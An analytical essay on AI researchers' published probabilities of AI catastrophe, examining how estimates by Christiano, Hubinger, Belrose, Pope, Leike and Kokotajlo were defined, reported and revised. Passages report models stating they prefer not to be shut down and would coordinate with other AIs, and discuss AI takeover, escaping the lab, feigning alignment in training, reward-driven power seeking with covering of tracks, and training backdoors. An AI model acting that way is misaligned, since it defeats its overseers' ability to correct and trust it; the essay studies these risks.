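Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop RLHF, has given many probabilities and, unlike Hendrycks, defined the event for most of them. In the spring of 2023 he gave estimates of 10–20% and then 50% within about a month. The estimates were for different questions and he held both at once, though the second looked like a revision of the first.

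### One podcast, two headlines

Scott Alexander's list of 25 March 2023 put Christiano at 10–20%. In late April, Christiano said on the *Bankless* podcast that there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also said that the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be as high as 50-50.

The second figure covers much more than takeover. Christiano imagined a transition of about a year, in which AI goes from being a pretty big deal to driving faster and faster change. He said many things may feel like AI problems simply because they happen soon after people build AI. A ruinous war during that year would count towards the 50%, even if no AI system had tried to take over.

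Two outlets reported the interview on 3 May. Fortune used the lower figure in its headline, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023). The Independent's headline used the higher one, a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". Online tables of p(doom) figures still list Christiano at 50%, dated 3 May.

Christiano had tried to prevent this six days before the headlines appeared. On 27 April he published a post called "My views on 'doom'", and he explained in the comments that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted the numbers he gave on a podcast.

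### The arithmetic of 22%, 20% and 46%

Christiano's post separates dying from having a bad future, since AI systems could take over without killing everyone. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a LessWrong post, sets out all the components of his list beside a flow diagram. They combine into five outcomes that don't overlap.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
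| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI that later does | 7% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but humanity ruins its future some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to Christiano's 22% for AI takeover. Adding the next two, 9% and 15%, gives 46%, his probability that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The fourth row covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

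He also put the probability that most people die within those ten years at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. He thought most people would survive in roughly half of takeovers, mainly because he found it plausible that AI systems would care about humans a little.

The podcast's "10 to 20%" for a takeover with many or most people dead corresponds to the 11% in this breakdown, and the "50-50" to the 46%. Alexander's 10–20% could refer to the 11%, the 15% or the 20%.

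One commenter, who put the probability of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, had mistakenly thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter also asked what to call the whole 46%, since "AI risk" seemed wrong when much of it did not come from AI systems acting against people.

Christiano's breakdown also allows a comparison with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who said in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of human extinction by 2050 at least 9%. Extinction by 2050 thus makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's total. The death of most people within ten years of powerful AI makes up at most 43% (20/46) of Christiano's. Christiano's total is almost four times Buterin's, but he expects a much smaller share of bad futures to end in human extinction.

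Christiano's categories are rough. He said "most humans die" meant that more than half do, and admitted that he had treated the 9% as if it were a probability of extinction when adding up the 46%. When a reader asked whether the 7% had a ten-year limit, he replied that nearly all of his takeover risk fell within ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish a figure with the limit from one without it.

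Only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job. He did not recommend deferring to that estimate, let alone to the others.

### How big a change has to be

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because he has considered new evidence but normally because his belief is too vague to fix to one number. One day he might say 50%, the next 66% and the next 33%.

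His example allows a rough estimate of how large a published change must be to count as more than noise. The three answers are odds of about 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. Suppose he is equally likely to give each of them on any day, and two interviews take place on unrelated days. Of the nine possible pairs of answers, three repeat the same number and two combine 33% with 66%, a fourfold difference in odds. Someone comparing the interviews would therefore see the odds rise or fall fourfold more than a fifth of the time, although nothing had changed.

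A normal distribution with the same spread can be used to estimate how large a change must be before mood becomes an unlikely explanation. The standard deviation of one answer is 0.57 in log odds, so the standard deviation of the difference between two answers is √2 × 0.57 = 0.80, and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 × 0.80 = 1.57. Since e^1.57 is 4.8, the change must multiply or divide the odds by about five.

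| First figure | A rise must reach | A fall must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 15% | 47% | 3% |
| 22% | 59% | 5% |
| 46% | 81% | 15% |

This assumes that the odds vary as much around 5% as around 50%, and Christiano gave an example only for the middle of the scale. It also ignores any reasons the person offers. Carlsmith's move from 5% to just over 10% roughly doubled his odds, so if his estimates vary as much as Christiano's, the two numbers alone would not show that he changed his mind. Carlsmith's essay about the mistake is much better evidence. Hendrycks's move from 20% to 80% multiplied the odds by 16, which is well beyond that variation. Christiano's apparent jump from 15% to 50% multiplied the odds by 5.7, so mood would have been a poor explanation even without the post.

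To reduce day-to-day variation, one commenter suggested reporting the average of many days' answers, perhaps with a range. If Christiano published the average of his estimates from nine unrelated days, the spread would shrink by a factor of three, and a rise from 15% to 23% would stand out. Averaging would not remove errors that he makes every day.

### Takeover if nobody tries to prevent it

One commenter under the post proposed splitting p(doom) into the probability of doom if society's response is absent or ineffective, and the probability that the response is good enough. The commenter put the first at 95% or more, because building such AI looked somewhat easier than aligning it. All later revisions would come from the second. The reaction to COVID and the race between AI companies had made the commenter more pessimistic about society's response, while some reactions to the pause letter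 and to Yudkowsky's TIME article had made the commenter slightly less pessimistic.

Christiano first guessed a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort at all, compared with 22% with realistic efforts. He then replaced the 22% with 15%, because the 50% covered only takeover by AI systems that humans build. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought eventual takeover was maybe 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

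On these numbers, effort prevents 70% of takeovers (35 of every 50). If the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit had persuaded Christiano that effort would prevent 80%, his probability would have fallen from 15% to 10%, which divides the odds by only 1.6. He could have become much more hopeful about governments and companies, and two interviews would probably not have shown it.

Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario. Firms want products that work, and their employees worry about safety, so some of the problem might get solved without any policy. He also found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. He was imagining a world in which police forces and armies buy AI to enforce laws and win wars, but governments pass few new laws against AI. The 35-point gap therefore includes the effect of companies' own safety work as well as government action.

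The commenter's 95% applies to a different case, in which people try something that proves insufficient for whatever the danger turns out to be, and only luck could save them. A probability close to 1 almost follows from that definition, so the figure isn't directly comparable to Christiano's 50%. Christiano still thought the two numbers reflected a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and he was not persuaded by the arguments that takeover is the strong default. He said that someone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures, to 30% and 44%.

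Another reader asked how much Christiano's estimate depended on timelines and on the pace of alignment research. He replied that it depended little on any research then under way, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. He wanted to know whether models would fake good behaviour in training, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. He did not say how a shorter timeline would change his estimate. His figures have no calendar deadline, so the earlier arrival of powerful AI could raise them only by leaving people less time to prepare.

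### Whether to publish a number at all

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, published on New Year's Day 2024, Isaac King takes a harsher view of this kind of confusion. He objects that people use the term for different events. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills everyone, while others include nuclear war and climate change. King also thinks the number has become a sign of group membership, and cites a Twitter joke that too low a p(doom) could now get you excluded from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". He advises people to name the exact event they mean, and to use ordinary language with anyone who doesn't think in probabilities.

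Christiano had followed the first piece of advice, to name the event, eight months earlier, but the tables still list his 50% without saying what it refers to. Naming the event helps only if people who repeat the number also mention the event.

The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that people who know the arguments would do better to discuss how the world might survive. But most people have never heard the arguments and don't know how worried researchers are. If one of them asks how likely AI is to kill everyone, an honest percentage conveys the worry at once. Asking other people for their number is also useful because it shows how familiar they are with the subject and leads naturally to asking why.

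Others have argued that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than "50%". The reply was that ordinary words at least don't imply precision. Christiano's own practice only partly supports using numbers, since he published 46% but asked readers to treat it as having about half a significant figure. He said he used numbers to communicate what he believed, and that no calibrated model had produced them. A figure used that way is probably better than an adjective for telling 5% from 50%, and useless for telling 40% from 50%.

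A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* defended the numbers, arguing that people who will never study the question may reasonably defer to the rough consensus of those they trust. Another participant in the debate warned that a forecast can hide the forecaster's own power, because someone who can affect the outcome is partly choosing it. This warning has applied more to Christiano since September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI.

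### Christiano's figures in 2026

In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He repeated that he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Two months later, he gave several more estimates in one week.

| When | Event | Condition | Deadline | Figure |
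|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | irreversible loss of control | as things stand | 1 year | 4% |
| 9 September | irreversible loss of control | as things stand | 3 years | 15% |
| November lectures | AI takeover | the fastest possible development | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" |
| November lectures | misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage | as things stand | 1 year | maybe 20% |
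| 16 November | AI takeover | as things stand | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | AI takeover | full speed, without precautions that slow it much | 1 year | significantly above 10% |

The lectures were the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Geoffrey Hinton organises. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano opened by calling the risk of takeover within three years high, and his coin-flip odds were for that period if development went at top speed. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, presented the coin flip as the odds for "the next year or so". As in 2023, a conditional figure reached readers without the full question it answered.

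The rise from 4% in September to about 10% in November is the closest thing to a documented revision in Christiano's record. Both figures concern humans losing control to AI within a year. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, only that the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. Even a rise to exactly 10% would have multiplied the odds by only 2.7, which is within his day-to-day variation.

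The reasons Christiano gave are stronger evidence than his numbers that his estimate really increased. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by the testing organisation METR.

In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% probability of takeover by human-built AI, with no deadline. In 2026, he gave 15% for loss of control within three years. His estimate of the risk over all time must therefore now be higher than 15%, probably by a good deal.

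Shorter timelines could account for most of this. Christiano told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows. If that chance stayed the same each year, the probability of superintelligence within three years would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Multiplying by the 22% takeover risk from 2023 gives

70% × 22% = about 15%.

The same calculation for one year gives about 7%, between his September and November figures. The match is partly luck, since he gave the one-in-three chance two months after the 15% and only for a world without a slowdown. Still, it shows he could have reached his 2026 numbers without changing his view of how dangerous powerful AI is once it exists.

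In 2023 Christiano gave a 50% chance of takeover by human-built AI if nobody tried to avoid it. In 2026 he again gave about 50%, this time for takeover within three years if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. If superintelligence is only 70% likely to arrive in that time, the risk once it arrives would be 50/70, or 71%. If it is certain to arrive, the risk is 50%, as before. So his estimate of the risk from unrestrained development has either stayed the same or risen somewhat.

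Christiano's explanation in the statement covers all three sources of change. He expects AI may soon automate AI research, which could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He worries that training AI agents to get as much reward as possible, as companies do, could motivate the agents to seek power and cover their tracks, and he thinks recent incidents suggest this isn't just theoretical. He also thinks the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he wrote of the "continued" difficulty of alignment and of a risk that had come very near, which fits a change driven mostly by timelines.

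### Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%"

In the same week as Christiano's statement, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was replying publicly to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, warning that its employees believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger said Coxon was right and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

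Hubinger named the outcome and the deadline, as King recommends, but he gave no earlier figure on the same question, so we can't tell from his number whether he has become more or less worried. Comparing it with an older estimate of his for existential catastrophe in general would mean comparing different events. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AI takeover at any time, thinks half of takeovers would kill everyone, and thinks 60% of those would happen within ten years. Their probability of extinction within the decade is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. They could truthfully say "40%" one year and "more than 10%" the next without having become more hopeful.

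Hubinger's figure also resembles Christiano's 11% from 2023, and both cover a decade. Christiano's decade starts when people build powerful AI, while Hubinger's began in September 2026. Christiano's estimate covers outcomes in which more than half of humanity dies, but Hubinger's covers only those in which everyone dies. If they held the same views, Hubinger's number should therefore be lower.

"More than 10%" is also only a lower bound. Hubinger could move from 11% to 60% and repeat the same sentence. He was more specific about the source of the danger. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), drawing on the BBC's coverage, reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself. His estimate therefore depends heavily on how soon self-improvement begins, and a delay of several years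 could lower it even if he learned nothing new about alignment.

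## Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope: low estimates based on how trained assistants behave

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published some of the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe among people who had engaged with the arguments for disaster in detail, and they defended them mainly with claims about alignment. Belrose worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, at the non-profit EleutherAI. Pope was an alignment researcher at Oregon State University. Christiano thought in 2023 that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, but Belrose and Pope thought people already knew quite a lot because they could see how training had affected existing models. The two found most of this evidence encouraging.

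### 5% in March 2023, 1% at the end of the year

Pope gave his first figure in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky's February 2023 appearance on the *Bankless* podcast. He wrote as an alignment insider "whose current estimate of doom is around 5%", but didn't define doom or give a deadline.

Late that year Pope and Belrose launched a website called AI Optimists with a joint essay, "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects future AI to work more like a brain, replied on 1 December with *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). He reports their estimate as a 1% risk of human extinction from future AI, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". He also argues against 1% as the probability that there will ever be a catastrophic AI takeover, which is a broader event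 than extinction unless every takeover ends in extinction.

The fivefold fall between the two figures, in under a year, isn't a documented revision, because the first is Pope's alone and concerns "doom", while the second is a joint figure. If Pope thought in March that one in five doom outcomes would kill everyone, his 5% already included a 1% chance of extinction. Even if both figures concern the same event, the odds fell by a factor of 5.2, and day-to-day variation like Christiano's could lower them by a factor of almost five.

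Belrose does not seem to have published any earlier percentage. Her September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely by limiting alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, raising the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, and pushing some research underground or to countries with looser rules. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, who hosted the essay on his blog, introduced Belrose as someone with "significant concerns about risks from AI". She and Pope published low estimates, but there seems to be no record of either lowering an earlier one.

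To reach a total of 1%, someone who gives powerful AI a 0.9 chance of arriving and containment a 0.5 chance of failing must put the chance of misalignment at about 0.02, which requires a strong argument that AI will be aligned. Carlsmith put his corresponding premise at 0.40.

### Developers can read and change every weight

Belrose had introduced the "white box" argument in her September essay. Parents who want a kind child can set an example and use rewards and punishments, but they can't open the child's brain and adjust it. Developers can read every weight in a neural network (the numbers that store what it has learned), and an optimisation algorithm can calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want. Developers can also reset a model between experiments, so that it never adapts to being tested. Belrose and Pope pointed out that parents' cruder methods work fairly well,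 since most adults absorb the values of their culture, and they expected developers' better tools to work better on AI.

Nate Soares, who skimmed the essay at a friend's request, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Having the weights gave him some hope, but the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. He agreed that people could probably work out eventually what happens inside these systems, but he thought they had to do so before building the systems that require that understanding.

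Byrnes illustrated the gap with a model that reliably answers "apple" to some prompt. He argued that finding a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't answer "banana" might take decades, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure can soon say why. But he granted that nobody could run the same optimisation on a mouse's brain, and he thought neither fact should settle anyone's view of the risk.

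Soares's objection weakens the argument about checking more than the argument about training. Developers can improve a weight without understanding it because the algorithm adjusts it for them, but they need some understanding to find out whether the finished system's goals are what they appear to be.

Belrose and Pope also dismissed the objection that users can jailbreak chatbots by writing prompts that get around the developer's rules. They counted a jailbreak as a way of controlling an AI. A jailbreak does give the user control, but alignment in the sense that matters for takeover means that the system does what its developers intend.

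### Training changes the learned system, and evolution did not

Yudkowsky often argues from evolution, as MIRI did with its example of contraception. On the podcast, he argued that people evolved to want honey and gazelle but now love ice cream, which did not exist when those tastes evolved. If training works the same way, a powerful AI will end up with goals that its developers never rewarded.

Pope thinks this comparison confuses two levels. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns. A person's knowledge and values are mostly stored in connections between neurons, which form during life and aren't inherited by children. The genome corresponds to an AI's training code, and the connections correspond to its weights. Evolution could therefore influence a person's values only indirectly, which Pope compares to sending a plane to a particular airport by choosing the shape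 of its fuselage at takeoff. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, acts on the weights directly.

The change from eating gazelle to eating ice cream is a misleading example for the same reason. Ancient and modern people are separate learners who learned from different data, so the change in diet doesn't show one trained mind changing its goals in new surroundings. In Pope's account, someone eats ice cream, their reward circuits fire, and they come to want more. Developers should therefore avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope concedes that this isn't easy, because modern reward functions are often learned too, and their creators don't know exactly what they reward.

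Belrose and Pope applied the same reasoning to deception. They argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the plan, because it could reuse that circuitry to improve performance. Byrnes answered that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He guesses that the brain changes desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so his example is mainly evidence against the safety of AI that learns as brains do.

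A more direct difficulty for language models is that gradient descent selects against a hidden goal only if the goal worsens performance. The imagined AI that makes diamonds while wanting digits of pi performs well because of its hidden goal. Another researcher who responded to the essay did not think anyone understood the biases of neural network training well enough to rule out such a system.

### Values are simple and common in the data

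Yudkowsky's standard example of a hard alignment task is to have an AI copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope considers this a bad test. He argues that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating strawberries, and that the training data contain almost no examples of anyone with that goal. How well a model learns a behaviour roughly depends on how many examples are available, and human writing contains many examples of people acting on ordinary human values. Pope also wouldn't want a method that worked equally well for every goal, because it would make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

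Pope also expects near-future AIs to be more like each other and more like us than Yudkowsky expects, because few training methods work well and most of the data come from human text. Pope cites researchers who trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40, as evidence that training has fewer real degrees of freedom than it seems to.

In their joint essay, Belrose and Pope also argue that a model should learn human values early in training, before it is capable enough to scheme against anyone. They reason that human values can't be very complicated, since ordinary children learn them, and that the values appear throughout the training data.

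Byrnes thinks Belrose and Pope have mixed up two accounts of human behaviour. In one, parents and society use rewards and punishments to shape children into decent adults. In the other, which he mostly believes, evolution gave people drives that make them want to fit in and care about others. He agrees that those drives may be simple, perhaps hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but says that nobody knows what that code is and that RLHF doesn't recover it. RLHF captures adult preferences, which are very different from innate drives, just as an adult's sense of humour is very different from the innate mechanism behind laughter. He might accept that RLHF captures adult preferences well, but he wants Belrose and Pope to argue for that directly.

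An AI could learn human values thoroughly without adopting them, an objection that also came up in Barnett's exchange with Yudkowsky. Belrose answered it in the comments on her pause essay. She wrote that internalising a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how training generalises, and people know a fair bit about that.

### How much a well-behaved assistant proves

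Pope says ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever user. In those failures the user is the adversary, and ChatGPT doesn't steer normal conversations towards inputs that would make it break the rules. Likewise, torture or starvation could make anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. Pope wants AIs that do the same, and thinks this is much easier than making them immune to every attack.

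This is why Pope rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of alignment to computer security. Attackers soon learn to get past a defence that stops 99% of attacks, but he argues that a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because nothing in the training process is searching for the other 1%. That is reasonable for one system. If developers train 100 powerful systems with independent 1% risks, the chance that at least one turns out badly is 63%, so it matters a great deal whether the others could contain it.

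Some evidence about assistants was less reassuring. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* cited a paper in which language models wrote that they preferred not to be shut down and were willing to coordinate with other AIs. Most of these tendencies increased with model size and the amount of RLHF. What a model writes about shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do, but these results make it hard to count more RLHF as simply good news.

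The disagreement is mainly about how a misaligned model of 2023 would have behaved. Someone who starts at even odds that a model is misaligned and then sees it behave well should lower that probability only to 44% if a misaligned model would have behaved this well 80% of the time, but to 9% if it would have done so 10% of the time. Belrose and Pope think bad goals would usually show up in weak systems, while Yudkowsky thinks weak systems behave well whether or not their goals are bad.

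### AI that people train differently, or don't bother to align

Byrnes mainly objects that the evidence comes from one kind of AI. He expects the most powerful systems to be closer to a brain, learning continuously from their own experience. Developers could not reset such a system and repeat an experiment in the same way, because it would change as soon as it read something new. Choosing what it sees would also give them less control, since it could make discoveries just by thinking. In the comments under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he worried that people would decide language models are safe, and that someone would then combine one with open-ended learning in the real world without anyone asking whether the old reasons for confidence still apply.

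Belrose flatly denied that the argument depended on language models. She thought it held for nearly any AI that developers align by optimising its weights directly. This illustration, which uses 1% for AI trained like today's language models, shows that the dispute greatly affects the total.

| Chance that powerful AI is trained differently | Catastrophe probability if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
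| 20% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 15.5% |

To keep an estimate of 1%, a person must be nearly sure that future AI systems will still be language models or that the optimistic arguments also apply to whatever replaces them.

Byrnes would still be pessimistic if alignment had an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. He thinks somebody will build an AI that single-mindedly pursues winning a war or making a fortune. Others will give AIs aspirations of their own because they think it unethical not to, or to see what happens. He therefore expects a world that contains both well-supervised AIs and ruthless ones, and leans towards thinking that humanity would lose. He accepts that reasonable people can disagree about this risk, but not that they can put it as low as 1%. If there is a 20% chance that someone releases a ruthless AI and a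 10% chance that the rest of the world then fails to stop it, the risk is already 2% even with alignment solved.

### Alex Turner's change of mind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had earlier proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power, seems more likely to have lowered his estimate for reasons to do with alignment. In March 2024 he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the alignment field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas", and he worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on them.

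According to an abstract of Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), there is too little evidence that future language models will pose an existential risk on their own, without someone prompting them towards large-scale tasks. If so, developers can rely more on trying things and correcting mistakes. But Turner remained concerned about people deliberately building agents, the automation of economic decisions, misuse by states and the centralisation of power. These are mostly governance risks, so his overall estimate may not have fallen as far as his confidence in the old arguments. He does not seem to have published comparable figures from before and after, or said how far his probability moved.

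An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum reported in *How did you update on AI Safety in 2023* that their estimate had fallen from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because governments had started to take AI seriously.

### Jan Leike: optimism and a range of 10–90%

In his post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, explained why he had become more optimistic about alignment. The post appeared on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, but most of its evidence predated ChatGPT.

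A few years earlier, Leike wrote, the likely path to AGI seemed to be training agents from scratch to win games. Such agents would know almost nothing about human values, whereas language models already know a lot about them and don't pursue goals of their own by default. Experiments had also gone better than he expected, since he had thought it reasonably likely when he started working on RLHF that it wouldn't really work. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with only about 50,000 human comparisons, and this improved people's ratings as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have. Leike would have been amazed by even a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in size.

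One result reassured him only in part. OpenAI had measured the gap between the flaws a model could detect in its own answers and the flaws it mentioned when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggested that models left out few of the flaws they could detect, but it did not shrink as models got larger.

Leike applied the rule of conservation of expected evidence without naming it. He would have worried more about future systems if current ones had been much harder to align, so finding them easier to align had to reduce his worry somewhat. He warned against reading too much into this, because people who win "on easy mode" might still fail "on hard mode".

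Leike wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research and have its work checked, so that no one would have to align a superintelligence directly. He thought checking the research would be easier than producing it. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The comparison is weaker when an AI is trying to fool the reviewers. For example, Leike noted that a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in training.

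In August 2023, Leike, who was by then co-leading OpenAI's project to align superintelligence within four years, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". But according to the website If Anyone Builds It, when an interviewer that year guessed a p(doom) of more than 10% and less than 90%, Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too."

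These statements can both be true. Put the chance that the plan works at 70%, the chance of catastrophe if it does at 5%, and the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't at 50%:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised ways the plan might fail to prevent a disaster. A model might learn to escape from the laboratory before it was useful for alignment research, or another company might deploy an unsafe system. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that useful work would come before any escape. He said that OpenAI's board had the last say on deployment and that governments would have to get involved. His main worry was knowing how aligned a system is, more than making it more aligned, because a sincere system and a pretending one look the same while people are watching.

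The top of Leike's range is harder to reconcile with his optimism. If his plan has a 70% chance of working, even a 60% total probability of catastrophe would require catastrophe to be certain when the plan fails and to happen 43% of the time when it works. He probably gave the range to avoid being precise. Holden Karnofsky used the same limits in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, where he had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Belrose and Pope's estimates are well below 10%, though they share much of Leike's evidence. The odds at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 81, so Leike could have changed his mind several times since while staying within it.

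### The low estimates in 2026

Belrose and Pope do not seem to have replaced their 1% estimate, and neither Turner nor Leike, who now works at Anthropic, seems to have published a more precise number. Pope's arguments won recognition from people who were more worried, though. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, awarded Pope a $50,000 first prize, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The winning essay argued against the idea that AI would suddenly become much more capable and lose its alignment with human values at the same time.

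Some pessimists now grant much of what the optimists observed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would find it a close call to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a median human would. In September 2026, he still put the probability of human extinction within ten years above 10%. The LessWrong post *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* suggests one reason, that people trust current models mostly because the models couldn't seize power if they tried. It also raises the worry that long training by reinforcement on extended tasks could produce systems with quite different motives, a version of Byrnes's 2023 objection. On the other side, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu still complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares offered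 parables instead of evidence.

The public mostly heard the higher numbers. In September 2026, Axios reported an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

Scott Aaronson's 2% was the lowest figure on Scott Alexander's list, *Why I am not as much of a doomer* (2023). In October 2026 he gave 5–50%, but for a broader definition of doom. If the bottom of that range is closest to the narrow event that the 2% covered, his odds rose by a factor of 2.6, too little to tell a change of mind from ordinary day-to-day variation.

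## Daniel Kokotajlo and others: the same events read in opposite directions

Belrose and Pope were reassured by the behaviour of trained models. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting AI progress, also became less worried in the spring of 2023, but nearly all his reasons concerned how people were reacting to AI. He gave them in the comments on Christiano's post breaking down his 46%. Someone replied that they agreed events were going better than expected, but that their own estimate of the risk had gone up.

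### Kokotajlo at 80%

Kokotajlo had an unusually detailed forecast to compare with events. In 2021 he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the AI progress he expected. He later recalled that at the time he saw about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and that the story was heading toward APS systems, the kind Carlsmith wrote about, in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028.

In spring 2023, readers of the story asked Kokotajlo how his views had held up. He replied that he now expected slightly shorter timelines and a faster takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). He put his p(doom) at "something like 80%" because he thought humanity's situation was "pretty dire". He didn't define doom or give a deadline.

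By then, most of Kokotajlo's work at OpenAI was testing whether models had dangerous capabilities. The tests were part of a plan for society to agree not to build sufficiently dangerous AI until researchers had done more work on alignment and security, and he was tentatively optimistic that the plan might succeed.

Another commenter put the probability at 10% at most, far below Kokotajlo's estimate, because they thought alignment was solvable. They were also impressed by a method that uses human preferences from the start of a model's training instead of adding them afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that alignment was solvable, but didn't see why this method would avoid the familiar problems, such as a model that behaves well only because it is in training.

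The commenter's other reason was that humanity might survive even with almost no progress on alignment. Holden Karnofsky had described this possibility in an essay on "success without dignity", whose title responds to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". In his scenario, alignment turns out to be so easy that a crude method works. Well-behaved systems then greatly outnumber bad ones, and the world is strange and dangerous but probably survives.

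Kokotajlo put the chance of surviving that way at about 10% and thought the commenter must put it at about 80%. Those figures leave each of them with the same remainder.

| | Doom | Survival with little progress on alignment | Survival some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter | 10% | about 80% | about 10% |
| Kokotajlo | about 80% | about 10% | about 10% |

On these rough numbers, the whole 70-point gap comes from one way of surviving. The commenter defended it by saying that alignment might be easy. Kokotajlo rejected it mainly because he thought events would move too fast for companies to take even the basic precautions Karnofsky listed. Companies were already skipping simpler ones, because they didn't take the problem seriously enough and had competitors to beat. Short timelines accounted for much of his 80% because they left institutions too little time, so a change in how institutions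 behaved could still change his estimate.

### Why his estimate fell

Weeks later, in a comment on Christiano's post, Kokotajlo explained a downward update. He warned that although he had thought through his timelines extremely well compared with most people, he felt "much more uncertain and unstable about p(doom)".

Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. The public and elites had responded better to the pause letter and Yudkowsky's podcast appearances than Kokotajlo expected, though he thought both were badly executed. The big laboratories, especially OpenAI, had said repeatedly that superintelligence might come soon, that it might kill everyone and that it needed regulation. He also saw more attention to these issues inside OpenAI.

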